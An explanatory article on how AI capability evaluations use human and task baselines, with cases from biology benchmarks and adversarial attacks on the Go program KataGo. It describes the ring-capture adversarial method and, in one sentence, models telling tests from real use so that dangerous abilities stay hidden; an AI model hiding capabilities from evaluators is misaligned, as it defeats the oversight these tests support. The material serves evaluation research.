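# Human-referenced and task-referenced baselines in AI capability evaluation

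## Comparing AI with people and testing it against a task

Capability evaluation means testing what an AI system can do. AI companies, government institutes and independent laboratories test models before release, and often afterward, and use the results to decide how strong a model's safeguards must be. Many of these tests concern dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. Interpreting a test score requires a baseline, or reference point. A model that answers 62% of the questions on a virology test correctly may be better than most virologists or worse than most students. Knowing how virologists and students scored would still not show whether the model could help a would-be attacker a great deal or not at all.

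Evaluators use two kinds of baseline. A human-referenced baseline is based on how people perform, such as experts' average score or the time a person needs. A task-referenced baseline is based on what a stated task requires, regardless of how well people do it. The phrase "human-level AI" tends to blur the two, because people who use it often compare AI with humans and then draw a conclusion about some task.

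### Where the distinction comes from

The psychologist Robert Glaser drew the distinction in 1963, in a short article about educational tests. The testing scholar James Popham tells the story in *Criterion-Referenced Measurement* (2014), an article for ASCD, an American association of educators. During the Second World War, Glaser had tested bomber-crew trainees by comparing each one's score with those of a norm group, made up of earlier trainees. This suited an air force with few openings and many applicants. In the late 1950s Glaser took up programmed instruction, in which students work through material in small steps and designers revise it until nearly everyone learns it. Nearly everyone then scored close to the top, so comparing students' scores with one another became pointless.

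Glaser's alternative was criterion-referenced measurement, which relates a score to a described skill or body of knowledge. Popham gives the example of a spelling test sampled from a list of 250 difficult words. On a criterion-referenced interpretation, a student who spells 90% of the sample correctly has mastered about 90% of the list. A norm-referenced interpretation of the same answers might put that student at the 98th percentile or the 30th, depending on how well the norm group spells. Popham insists that these terms describe interpretations, not tests. Likewise, one evaluator can compare a model's score on an AI benchmark with an expert average, while another uses the same score to judge which tasks the model can do.

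### The forms of human reference

The simplest human reference is parity with an average, meaning that a system does as well as a typical member of some group. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) reports that specialists average about 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, while leading models score 85 to 88%.

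A percentile gives the share of people a system outperforms. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, bases its scheme on percentiles. It divides cognition into ten faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition, and proposes giving the same tasks, under the same conditions, to AI systems and to a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The result would be a capability profile, which shows a system's level in each faculty instead of one overall score. A system above the median in all ten faculties would match at least half the sample in each, and one at the 99th percentile in all ten would match almost everyone in the sample. Burnell and colleagues warn, however, that no practical sample will contain the full range of human ability.

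A third form uses human working time. Evaluators record how long skilled people need for various tasks and then find the length of task that a model can complete, so a manager can estimate roughly how large a job to hand over. Replacing a worker is a more demanding reference, and an old one. Mark Gubrud's 1997 definition of artificial general intelligence, which Burnell and colleagues quote, covers systems usable in "essentially any phase of operations where a human intelligence would otherwise be needed". Whether an employer could do without the person depends on matters that a test of ability usually leaves out, such as speed. A system that fixes a software bug in one minute is worth more than one that takes six hours.

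Uplift is the difference between what people achieve with an AI and what similar people achieve without it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, uses a similar definition, in which the comparison is with existing tools such as internet search and is often made in a randomised trial. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes such studies among its priorities for biological and chemical security. Uplift measures what a model adds to a given group's abilities, not how well the model itself scores on a test. A model could outscore every expert and still give little uplift because its users cannot follow the advice or obtain the materials. Trials of AI help with biology questions and plans measure uplift on written work, which does not require materials.

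All of these depend on which people are chosen. Romero and colleagues complain that AI researchers tend to use whoever is easy to recruit, such as graduate students, collaborators or crowd workers, and then speak of "human level" as though the sample represented all of humanity. McCaslin and colleagues note that developers sometimes report that a model is "above human average" without defining how expert those humans were. A more representative sample is not always better. DeepMind's cross-section of educated adults is a sensible norm group for general cognition, but it would be nearly useless for a question about pathogens, since hardly anyone in it could do the work that worries the evaluator.

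### What a task standard has to specify

Testing a system against a task takes more preparation than comparing it with people, because the evaluator must first define the task. The question "Can the model help to make a pathogen?" is too vague to answer. The evaluator must specify the outcome and when it counts as reached, for example when the actor has a written protocol or when they have a living virus. The definition also needs to cover the actor's skills, which differ between a trained biologist and a beginner, and the money, equipment and help available to them. It needs a time limit, because many projects that are infeasible in a month are feasible in ten years. Finally, it must include the physical constraints that good advice can't remove, such as a material that nobody will sell to the actor.

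The success rate that matters depends on the consequences of failure, so a system with a low success rate may be more dangerous than one with a high rate. Suppose a system succeeds in one attempt out of ten. If attempts take little effort, are independent and go unnoticed, ten of them produce at least one success with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Suppose another system faces a task of ten consecutive steps with no second tries, and completes each step nine times out of ten. It completes the whole task with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

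McCaslin and colleagues show how to write such a description. In their example, a developer is concerned with a small group whose members have at most an undergraduate degree in science or engineering and about $15,000 to spend, and who want to synthesise one of the most tightly controlled pathogens. The developer assumes that specialised laboratory technique is a major barrier for them, and so tests whether the model gives good advice on it. Writing down these assumptions lets readers dispute them. The description still lacks a time limit and a success rate.

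A fuller checklist appears in CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, which Carter Musheno wrote for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington. It recommends that evaluators of dangerous capabilities measure six things:

1. which harm is at issue, and at what point it counts as reached;
2. who the actor is, and what that actor already has;
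3. which obstacle the model takes away or lowers;
4. how much faster, larger in scale, more dependable or harder to detect the harmful act becomes, and how much less skill it takes;
5. what people must still do themselves, and which physical limits still stand;
6. whether defenders could use the same ability.

Musheno explains the list with a metaphor of ladders and gates. The gate is the point beyond which a given harm becomes feasible for a given actor, and its height represents the difficulty of causing the harm, not its severity. The ladder is the actor's expertise, money, materials and access, and AI can add rungs to it. The risk a model poses therefore depends on who uses it. For example, a model may explain uranium enrichment without supplying centrifuges, so a novice stays far below the gate, while a state with a civilian nuclear industry may come closer to it.

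The CSIS list combines the two kinds of baseline. The outcome, the actor and the remaining constraints describe a task. The change in speed or scale is relative to what the actor could do with existing tools, so it measures uplift. Combining them seems reasonable, since a harm that is feasible with AI may have been just as feasible before. An evaluator using the list would still have to specify how long the actor has and how often the attempt must succeed.

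A weakness of task standards, which educational testers ran into early, is that somebody has to choose the pass mark. Glass (1976) argued in *Standards and Criteria* that such marks are nearly always arbitrary. In one experiment Glass discussed, the same eight judges set a minimum score for a professional examination by two respectable methods, and got 69% of the questions with one and 46% with the other. Glass estimated that about 7% of candidates would pass under the stricter mark and 63% under the looser one. Other marks turned out to be norms, set by how people perform. California, for example, set the passing score of its high school proficiency examination at the median score of graduating seniors. An AI company that places its danger threshold at "expert-level" advice similarly defines it by human performance.

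Glass's objection about arbitrariness is weaker when the outcome is physical, such as whether a virus grows or an intruder gets the files. The arbitrariness returns when a written test score is used in place of the outcome. Evaluators of weapons-related abilities usually have to accept such a substitute because testing the real outcome would be too dangerous.

### A worked example

The two kinds of baseline can lead to different conclusions, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that a harmful task draws on three abilities, each scored from 0 to 100: knowledge, planning, and recovery from errors. The usual route to the outcome requires scores of at least 60, 50 and 40, respectively, and a surplus in one ability does not make up for a shortfall in another. The table compares a leading expert, an ordinary specialist and two AI systems. Its last column covers a second route, which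 requires at least 95, 20 and 30.

| | Knowledge | Planning | Recovery | Average | Usual route (60, 50, 40) | Second route (95, 20, 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 90 | 70 | 80 | 80 | Yes | No |
| Specialist | 65 | 60 | 50 | 58 | Yes | No |
| System A | 95 | 55 | 45 | 65 | Yes | Yes |
| System B | 99 | 95 | 30 | 75 | No | Yes |

The usual route alone can misjudge both systems. System A is below the expert on planning and far below on recovery, but it can do the task. Parity is therefore not necessary, and anyone who waited for A to equal the expert before worrying would wait too long. Parity on an average is not sufficient either. System B beats the expert on two of the three abilities and has a higher average than A or the specialist, but it cannot do the task because its score of 30 is below the required 40. Matching a capable person on every ability at once would be sufficient,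 as far as abilities go, but that is a much stronger claim than most statements about human level make.

Uneven profiles like B's are common. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, described leading systems as "jagged" because they answered expert-level science questions but had trouble counting the objects in a picture. Go programs that beat champions but lost to amateurs are an earlier example. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) argues that a model can be very good on average and still be hard to use well, because its user cannot easily tell where it is competent and where it is not.

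The task standard has so far given the right answer where the human comparison gave the wrong one, but it fails when it does not account for the second route. This route requires a lot of knowledge, such as knowledge of an obscure shortcut, and little planning or recovery. System B can take it, so an evaluator who had fixed the requirements at 60, 50 and 40 would have wrongly declared B safe. This mistake is easy to make because the expert, who scores 90 for knowledge, cannot take the second route. People who write task standards usually learn what a task requires by studying how experts do it, and experts have no occasion to discover a route they cannot take. A task standard written this way therefore still includes a human reference. In general, a system can do a task if it meets every requirement of at least one route, and nobody can be sure of having listed all the routes.

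The example simplifies by treating the floors as rigid. People who are weak at one thing can often compensate for it. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) describes a procrastinating student who works harder after a bad midterm grade, and argues that current models often lack the self-monitoring needed to compensate in this way. If a system has that self-monitoring, or a human partner supplies it, the floors are less rigid than the table implies.

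### Ruling out

Much dangerous-capability testing has aimed only to rule out a capability, which means finding a result poor enough to show that the model lacks it. McCaslin and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer who gives a model a multiple-choice test on laboratory troubleshooting and announces beforehand how it will interpret the score. Science and engineering undergraduates score 60% on the test. If the model scores lower, the developer will treat the result as strong evidence that it lacks expert-level skill, but a score of 60% or more will count only as minor evidence that it has that skill and will call for further testing.

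A low score is more informative than a high one because the test is easier than the task. A model that could guide real laboratory work should pass, but so will many models that could not. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 5% of capable models and 70% of incapable ones would fall below the line. A low score then multiplies the odds that the model is incapable by 14 (0.70 divided by 0.05), while a high score multiplies the odds that it is capable by only about 3 (0.95 divided by 0.30). The human baseline helps interpret a low score because undergraduates are not expert troubleshooters, so a model that cannot match them on an easy version of the job is unlikely to be one.

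The method weakens once systems pass the human score. If general progress means that 90% of incapable models also pass, compared with 95% of capable ones, a high score multiplies the odds that a model is capable by only 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. A low score would still be informative, but few models would get one. The evaluator then can neither rule out the capability nor confirm it. Several developers were in this position in 2025. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, they released new models with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models could meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The decision was defensible given that uncertainty, but it is easy to misread as a finding that the models did give such help.

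Near the top of the scale, even comparisons between models fail, the same difficulty Glaser had with successful teaching. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) cites a study that found signs of this in nearly half of 60 widely used benchmarks, and tests a partial remedy. An AI judge compared how different models worked in pairs of transcripts where both had solved the same easy problems correctly. Its comparisons predicted the models' ability on harder problems with about a fifth of the error of a baseline that used only the saturated scores. However, judges calibrated on models from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models, which arrived in early 2025, and underestimating a model is more dangerous than overestimating it when the goal is to rule out a capability.

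Low scores can also mislead. A model may do badly because of weak elicitation, meaning that the testers' prompts, tools, time or skill failed to draw out what it can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could stay hidden. Even a sound test may measure an ability that is needed for only one way of doing a task. For example, an error-recovery test with a threshold of 40 would clear System B, which can achieve the same result another way.

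### What human references are good for

Human references are still needed despite these problems, partly because they are easy to understand. Romero and colleagues strongly criticize how researchers collect human baselines, but they defend using them, partly because policymakers and the public have an intuition of what people can and cannot do. A minister learns much more from hearing that a model troubleshoots experiments as well as a doctoral student than from a benchmark score alone. But people who pass a bar examination can usually also count the chairs in a room, so listeners assume the model has a breadth of competence that the comparison never measured. *Cognitive Dark Matter* calls such expectations about how AI ability carries over from task to task "dramatically off the mark". A human comparison is most informative when the speaker limits it to the task that both the people and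 the model were tested on.

Human references also help show who could already do harm, which a task standard alone cannot. Suppose an evaluator establishes that a beginner with a certain model can complete a dangerous procedure. The model has changed little if beginners with a search engine could complete it last year, but a great deal if only a few hundred specialists could. Distinguishing these cases requires knowing what different kinds of people can achieve without the model, so CSIS recommends comparing what novices, experts, organisations and states can accomplish with and without it.

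Questions about labour are comparative from the start. An employer deciding whether to use an AI system in place of a bookkeeper wants to know how the two compare on errors, speed and cost. General test scores are a poor guide to that, and Burnell and colleagues say their cognitive profiles do not replace end-to-end tests, which follow a whole piece of work through to its result in the setting where the system will be used. Even here, parity is not quite the right bar, because an employer may well accept a system that makes somewhat more mistakes than the bookkeeper if it costs a hundredth as much and someone can check its work.

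## Go programs that beat champions and lost to amateurs

In 2022 the Go program KataGo was far stronger than any person by the usual measure, but it lost almost every game to a program that beginners could beat.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and whoever controls more of the board wins. AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol in four games out of five in 2016. KataGo, which David Wu published in 2019, works in a similar way. A neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then tries sequences of moves. Programmers measure the search in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines before each move. KataGo's network learned by playing tens of millions of games against itself.

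### How strong KataGo was

Go players often use Elo ratings to compare their strength. A player rated *d* points above an opponent is expected to win a share 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of the games between them, which is about 91% for a 400-point lead.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) estimated KataGo's rating on the human scale indirectly, starting from ELF OpenGo, an older program that had won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. The paper assumed that ELF OpenGo would beat the best living player at least nine times in ten, which put it 400 points above that player's rating of 3,845. It then used matches between programs to estimate KataGo's rating relative to ELF OpenGo's. Without any search, KataGo's network rated about 2,740, the level of a weak professional. With 512 search visits, it rated about 4,500, at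 which the Elo formula gives the best human about one win in 44 games.

This estimate assumes that strength can be measured on a single scale, so if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A should usually beat C.

### Training an opponent to find a weakness

Wang and colleagues trained a program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary played against fixed copies of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but it had no access to the network's weights. It began with random play against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as its results improved.

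The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, by inducing it to pass too early under the scoring rules for computer Go. The researchers blocked this trick and trained a second adversary, using 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The second adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 visits per move, a setting well beyond human strength. KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games when given ten million visits per move, which take over an hour on high-end consumer hardware. Yet after more than 2,300 games on a public server, the adversary ranked around 17 kyu, a novice's level, and one of the researchers, also a novice, beat it.

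The second adversary won by capturing rings of stones. In Go, connected stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures a group by occupying every empty point next to it. The adversary first builds a small group that looks lost. KataGo surrounds it with a chain of stones that closes into a ring, and the adversary surrounds the ring from the outside. KataGo has many chances to save the ring, but its network rates the ring as safe. In one game that Wang and colleagues analysed, KataGo was ahead by move 9 and could have saved its ring at any time before move 189. They thought even someone who had played for a few months might have found the saving move. In such games, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture.

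Wu suspects that the network passes information about liberties along the chain but cannot detect when that information has gone all the way around, so it counts the same liberties repeatedly. Wang and colleagues found that changing a stone or two to break a ring could greatly change KataGo's evaluation, even when the change barely affected the real state of the game. This is good evidence that the ring triggers the error, but it doesn't confirm the double counting. Rings are rare in normal play, so KataGo's training games probably contained few of them.

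People could also use the method. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers, was an American player ranked one level below the top amateur level, according to American Go Association news. Pelrine learned the method from the adversary's game records and, without a computer's help, won 14 of 15 games against a customised KataGo, the strongest program available on the server. Pelrine even won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage. Still, finding the weakness had taken about a million games of computer training. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo for years, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before.

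### Attempts to repair it

In December 2022 Wu began starting about 0.08% of KataGo's training games from positions with rings. By May 2023 the original adversary won none of 400 games against a new version using a modest amount of search. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of games against the same version using 4,096 visits.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) attacked later versions of KataGo and tried two other repairs. They alternately trained an attacker and a defender for nine rounds, and separately replaced KataGo's convolutional network, a design that may judge groups too locally, with a transformer, the type of network behind language models. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the transformer program is just short of superhuman strength. The table gives the results of new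 or retrained attackers. The 27% for December 2023 comes from *Beyond the Board*, an article by the research organisation FAR.AI.

| Repair | KataGo's visits per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
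| Nine rounds of attack and defence, new attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, final-round attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

The repairs helped. The attacker that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096, and attacks generally needed more computing power than before. But all the attackers in the table won with variants of the ring, and a person can defend against each variant about as easily as the others. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) describes a network that combines the two designs and cut an adversary program's success rate from 70% to 24%. That is encouraging, but KataGo's earlier repairs also worked against a known attacker until somebody trained a new one.

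### What the average left out

KataGo's rating was an average over the games it usually played. Suppose, with invented figures, that it wins 98% of ordinary games and 3% of games with a ring. If one game in 1,000 has a ring, it wins 97.9% of all games, a drop too small to notice. Against an opponent who can produce a ring in 95% of games, it wins only about 8%. More matches against professionals would have measured the average more precisely, but they would not have revealed a failure that no competent player would make.

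The case also illustrates the opposite mistake, which is to underestimate a system because it lacks an ability that human experts have. Judging whether a large group is safe is basic to Go, so anyone who studied champions to list the requirements for beating one would have included it. That person might have seen KataGo misjudge a ring-shaped group and concluded that it was years away from beating professionals. KataGo was already much stronger than they were, much as System B in the earlier three-ability example could use a method unavailable to the expert.

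### When something else can replace a missing skill

The substitution argument generalises this second lesson. A system that is worse than people at one part of a task may still achieve the result by being much better at another. Its weakness is reassuring only if every way of doing the task depends on that skill.

When IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, grandmasters probably still had better intuition about positions, but the computer made up for it by calculating. Go was harder to win that way. During AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, Fortune (2016) reported that Google executives thought the game had too many possible moves for brute-force calculation, so the program had to approximate human intuition. Calculation could not replace judgment entirely, but it added a great deal once a program had some judgment. Wang and colleagues estimated that 512 visits of search raised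 KataGo's rating by about 1,760 points.

Search can replace a missing skill if the system can generate the options, try them with little compute and recognise a good result. KataGo had trouble with recognition because its search relies on the network to judge the positions it reaches. An error about rings therefore persists until the search looks far enough ahead to find the capture itself. Wang and colleagues examined ten positions in which KataGo had made its decisive mistake with 1,600 visits. With 500,000 visits, it avoided the mistake in eight of them. However, an adversary trained against KataGo with more search made captures that came an average of 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance, instead of 6.4. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits, it still chose a losing move with a billion.

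Speed has a similar limit. It allows more attempts, but these help only if they fail for different reasons and someone can tell which one succeeded. In mathematics, a program such as Lean can check every logical step of a proof written in its language, so failed attempts waste little besides computing time. In a laboratory, someone following a model's advice may not discover a wrong step until the experiment fails weeks later. Broad knowledge can replace skill when somebody has already written down the answer, perhaps in another field, but not when the answer depends on a fact nobody has recorded, such as whether a particular batch of cells is contaminated.

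Developers can also hand-code a skill that the network lacks. A ladder, a chase that zigzags across the board, is often the first tactic a Go beginner learns, yet many programs misjudge ladders even with thousands of search visits. KataGo has a hand-written routine that reads ladders for the network. This works well, but only because KataGo's developer knew about the problem.

Whether a program can win without a particular skill can depend on its opponent. KataGo could beat professionals without judging rings of stones correctly, since professionals rarely made them, but it needed that skill once players began making rings on purpose.

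The Go case cannot show whether any AI system can help someone make a pathogen or break into a computer network. Go has fixed rules and complete information, practice takes few resources, and a player needs no materials or laboratory skill. The loss rates also came from games against opponents trained to find a weakness. A comparable weakness might never matter in work with cell cultures, where no opponent is looking for gaps in a model's knowledge, but a network's defenders might well exploit one. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable.

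### Performance and competence

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, offers a way to interpret such failures by distinguishing competence, which is what a system knows, from performance, which is what it does when tested. Babies stare longer at objects that appear to float, so they know something about gravity, but they drop their toys as if they didn't because their motor control is poor.

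Machines can have the same problem, and weak elicitation is one cause. Image classifiers have confidently labelled meaningless patterns as crossword puzzles or armadillos, but these answers look less absurd given that the classifiers had to pick from a fixed list of labels. When Zhou and Firestone had people choose from such labels, the people agreed with the machines more often than chance would predict. In other cases, a fair test confirms the difference between people and machines. Nine image networks of the time performed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same, a task that people find trivial, and Firestone argues that the test conditions do not explain the gap.

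Good performance can also mislead about competence. KataGo's wins suggested a general ability to judge groups that it did not have. Its losses probably reflect a real gap, since it played under normal rules with a full view of the board and ample time. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes "human-level" systems, which match people's accuracy, from "human-like" ones, which also make similar errors. KataGo was well above human level without being human-like, so people's usual mistakes were a poor guide to its own.

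Human scores also measure only performance. *H-ARC* (2024), a study of people solving abstract visual puzzles, warns that its averages describe internet workers paid at a given rate and could change with different incentives, time pressure or participants. Critics of AI sometimes compare a machine's actual score with an idealised person instead, a bias that *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls "anthropofabulation".

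## Expert scores in biology tests

When AI companies test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, they often compare its answers with those of scientists. The scientists' score depends on which people, questions, working conditions and scoring rule the testers choose. These choices can change the score by tens of percentage points, enough to determine whether the model scores above or below the experts.

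The main example is the Virology Capabilities Test, published in April 2025 by the Center for AI Safety and SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), a commentary by people who worked on the test, 57 virologists helped to develop its 322 questions, many of which came from problems in their own experiments. The questions cover laboratory troubleshooting. SecureBio chose virology methods that could serve harmful as well as legitimate ends, and left out general molecular biology and overtly hazardous material.

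### How an expert baseline is made

Testers first decide who counts as an expert. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two different groups. SecureBio recruited 36 virology experts for its test. For a test on general laboratory protocols, OpenAI recruited 19 scientists with a PhD and more than a year of laboratory experience, criteria that a recently graduated plant biologist would meet.

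Evaluators must next decide which questions to give each person. SecureBio gave its virologists questions from their own sub-fields, excluding any they had written or reviewed. Matching questions to sub-fields raises the human score. In a hypothetical example, a virologist answers 30% of questions correctly in one sub-field, which makes up a tenth of the test, and 10% elsewhere. The matched score is 30%, but the score on the whole test would be 12%. The matched score is fairer for judging whether a model could replace a specialist someone might consult. However, it doesn't reflect the model's ability to answer questions in every sub-field, which no single virologist can do.

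Matching also leaves each expert with fewer questions. SecureBio notes that experts often answer only part of a test. On its World Class Bio test, which covers knowledge that only a handful of specialists have, one expert answered two questions, and a score based on so few answers depends mostly on luck.

Expert scores also depend on time and reference material. An essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence describes a UK government test of weapons-relevant biology in which PhD students spent an hour on each question and could look up anything online. The leading models of the time did about as well as the students. The essay also notes that in ProtocolQA, a test by the research organisation FutureHouse, human participants could use tools but the models could not. The models' lower scores on that test may therefore be partly due to lacking web search rather than knowing less biology.

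Pay affects how hard people try. McCaslin and colleagues warn that poorly motivated experts produce a baseline that is too low, which makes a model look more dangerous than it is. In their hypothetical example of good practice, participants have eight hours, earn $200 an hour and get a bonus of up to $200 for a high score.

The scoring rule has a large effect on virology test scores. Each question ends with four to ten statements, and a person or model gets credit only for selecting all the true statements and none of the false ones. SecureBio's experts averaged 22.1%, but they may have judged most individual statements correctly. If a question has five statements and an expert judges each one correctly with probability 0.74, independently of the others, the chance of getting the whole question right is 0.74⁵, or about 22%. At a probability of 0.89, the expected score would be about 56%,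 roughly what GPT-6 Astra scored in September 2026. On these simplified assumptions, a gap of 15 points on single statements becomes a gap of 34 points on the test.

Finally, testers have to choose a statistic. The mean on the virology test was 22.1%, while the 78th percentile was 30.8%, which OpenAI rounds to 31% and uses as its threshold. Part of the difference may be luck. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 36 equally skilled experts each answer 30 questions, with a 22% chance of getting each one right. Luck alone would put the 80th percentile at about 28% and the best score at about 38%, so a baseline based on the best score would partly reflect luck.

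OpenAI has also used a "consensus" baseline, which takes the experts' most common answer to each question and scores those answers as though one person had given them. The consensus usually scores higher than the individual experts. For example, if three experts each miss a different one of three questions, the majority answer is right on all three. On OpenAI's 60-question test of tacit knowledge, meaning know-how that people pick up through practice and seldom write down, the consensus score was 80% and the median expert scored 57%. In 2024 OpenAI reported that o1 and its other models scored above the median expert but that none scored above the consensus, so whether the models had overtaken experts depended on which baseline was used.

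### What the answer format changes

Expert scores on ProtocolQA depend heavily on the answer format. Each question describes the failed result of a published laboratory protocol that has been altered to contain a serious error, and asks how to fix the procedure. The two reported expert scores, about 79% and 54%, come from different versions of the test.

The 79% expert score is from FutureHouse's original version of ProtocolQA, which is multiple choice. *LabCompiler* (2026), a paper on turning written protocols into laboratory work, reports human scores on 108 public questions of 0.91 for coverage, 0.87 for precision and 0.79 for accuracy. Participants could decline to answer, so coverage is the share of questions they attempted, precision is the share of attempted questions they got right, and accuracy is the product of the two. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 78% on ProtocolQA, according to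 AI Frontiers, which is nearly the same as the experts' score.

OpenAI removed the answer choices from 108 of the ProtocolQA questions and asked for short written answers. The 19 scientists who took this version had a median score of 42%, and a second, higher figure from the same group was 54%. In August 2025, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reported that every model tested scored below both figures. This included o3, which had the highest score of the models and was level with experts on the multiple-choice version.

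Removing the answer choices makes the task harder because the choices show people where to look and let them guess. The 79% and 54% also come from different people and are different statistics. The 79% is an average, and its closest equivalent in the written version is the median of 42%, so the drop is closer to 37 points than 25.

OpenAI describes the 54% as the consensus score in its 2025 card but as the 80th percentile in its Astra card. The first describes a hypothetical panel and the second a strong individual. If the 54% is a percentile, it depends on very few people, because the 80th percentile of 19 scientists lies between the fourth-best and fifth-best scores.

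Written answers also create a grading problem. Models tend to suggest several changes by default, so *LABBench2* (2026), which introduces a successor to ProtocolQA, tells them to name only one important error. This simplifies grading, but it may understate how useful a model is to someone who could quickly try each suggestion.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, found that OpenAI had first tested o3 on a version of the virology test that asks for a single correct answer. Both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%, so o3 seemed no better. When SecureBio asked for the complete set of correct answers, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%. Both models had probably reached the ceiling on the easier version.

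Differences in test format can also make comparisons with people misleading. Google DeepMind's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 Pro gave no expert scores for its biology and chemistry tests, so Reed and colleagues added them from other publications. The model scored higher than the experts on three tests and plausibly within the margin of error on three more. Reed and colleagues point out, however, that the experts took the harder version of the virology test and the model took the easier one. That comparison therefore favors the model. OpenAI's card from August 2025 gives another human average, 40%, for a set of 350 virology questions from SecureBio. The 40% and the 22.1% are not competing estimates of how much virologists know.

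According to AI Frontiers, experts scored 60% on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which tests conceptual knowledge, and 38% on BioLP-bench, another test of protocol troubleshooting. In 2025, OpenAI's o1 scored around 87% on WMDP, and its o4-mini scored 34% on BioLP-bench. "Expert level" meant anything from 22% to 79% correct, depending on the test, and models reached it first on the tests of theory.

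### Where current models stand

The virology results attracted attention in 2025 because of the percentiles. AI Frontiers reported that GPT-4o had outscored 53% of the experts, Gemini 1.5 Pro 67%, Claude Sonnet 3.5 75%, o1 89% and o3 95%. There were 36 experts, so each one accounts for almost three percentile points, and o3 outscored about two more experts than o1 did.

In April 2026, SecureBio tested a newer model, a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0% and beat every expert who had taken the test, as Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had already done. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives OpenAI's next model a score of about 54% and ranks it above every expert on all four of SecureBio's knowledge tests. GPT-6 Astra scored 55.78% in September. Expert percentiles can no longer separate these models because they all beat every expert, but raw scores still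 can, since even Astra gets more than 40% of the questions wrong.

OpenAI used four tests of laboratory troubleshooting to judge whether Astra could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. The last column of the table counts every refusal as a correct answer, which gives a cautious upper limit.

| Test | Human figure used as threshold | Astra | Astra, refusals counted as correct |
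|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 31% (about the 80th percentile of 36 experts) | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| ProtocolQA, written answers | 54% (80th percentile of 19 experts) | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% (expert consensus) | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% (80th percentile of 12 experts) | 48.44% | 63.46% |

TroubleshootingBench consists of 156 questions about protocols that scientists had used themselves and that are not available online. On the tacit-knowledge test, the conclusion depends entirely on how refusals are scored. OpenAI's cautious choice to count them as correct seems right, because a model that refuses may still know the answer, and someone who got around its safeguards might well obtain it. The 90% score is therefore an upper limit on what the model knows.

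ProtocolQA is the exception. Astra's 41.36% is less than one question short of the median expert's 42%, and its adjusted score is above the median, so "below experts" here means below a strong expert. It is also strange that Astra beats the experts' 80th percentile on unpublished protocols but not on well-known ones with glaring errors. Differences in the grading or between the two groups of experts may explain this better than a real gap in the model's laboratory knowledge.

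OpenAI concluded that it should treat Astra as able to give novices this kind of help, as a precaution. It is considering retiring the tacit-knowledge test and TroubleshootingBench because models may have reached the tests' ceilings. Anthropic reached a similar judgment about Claude Mythos 5.1. It considers the model able to help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, but unable to replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. A review by MCNAIR urged Anthropic to work with outside organisations on new tests of whether models can replace these experts, and to run more evaluations with human participants.

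### From a low score to a safe model

While models still scored below experts, developers had a straightforward argument for safety. Making a pathogen involves laboratory problems that an expert adviser could solve but beginners cannot. If a model answers troubleshooting questions worse than experts do, it cannot take the adviser's place. Reed and colleagues therefore call expert performance a natural threshold for ruling out risk.

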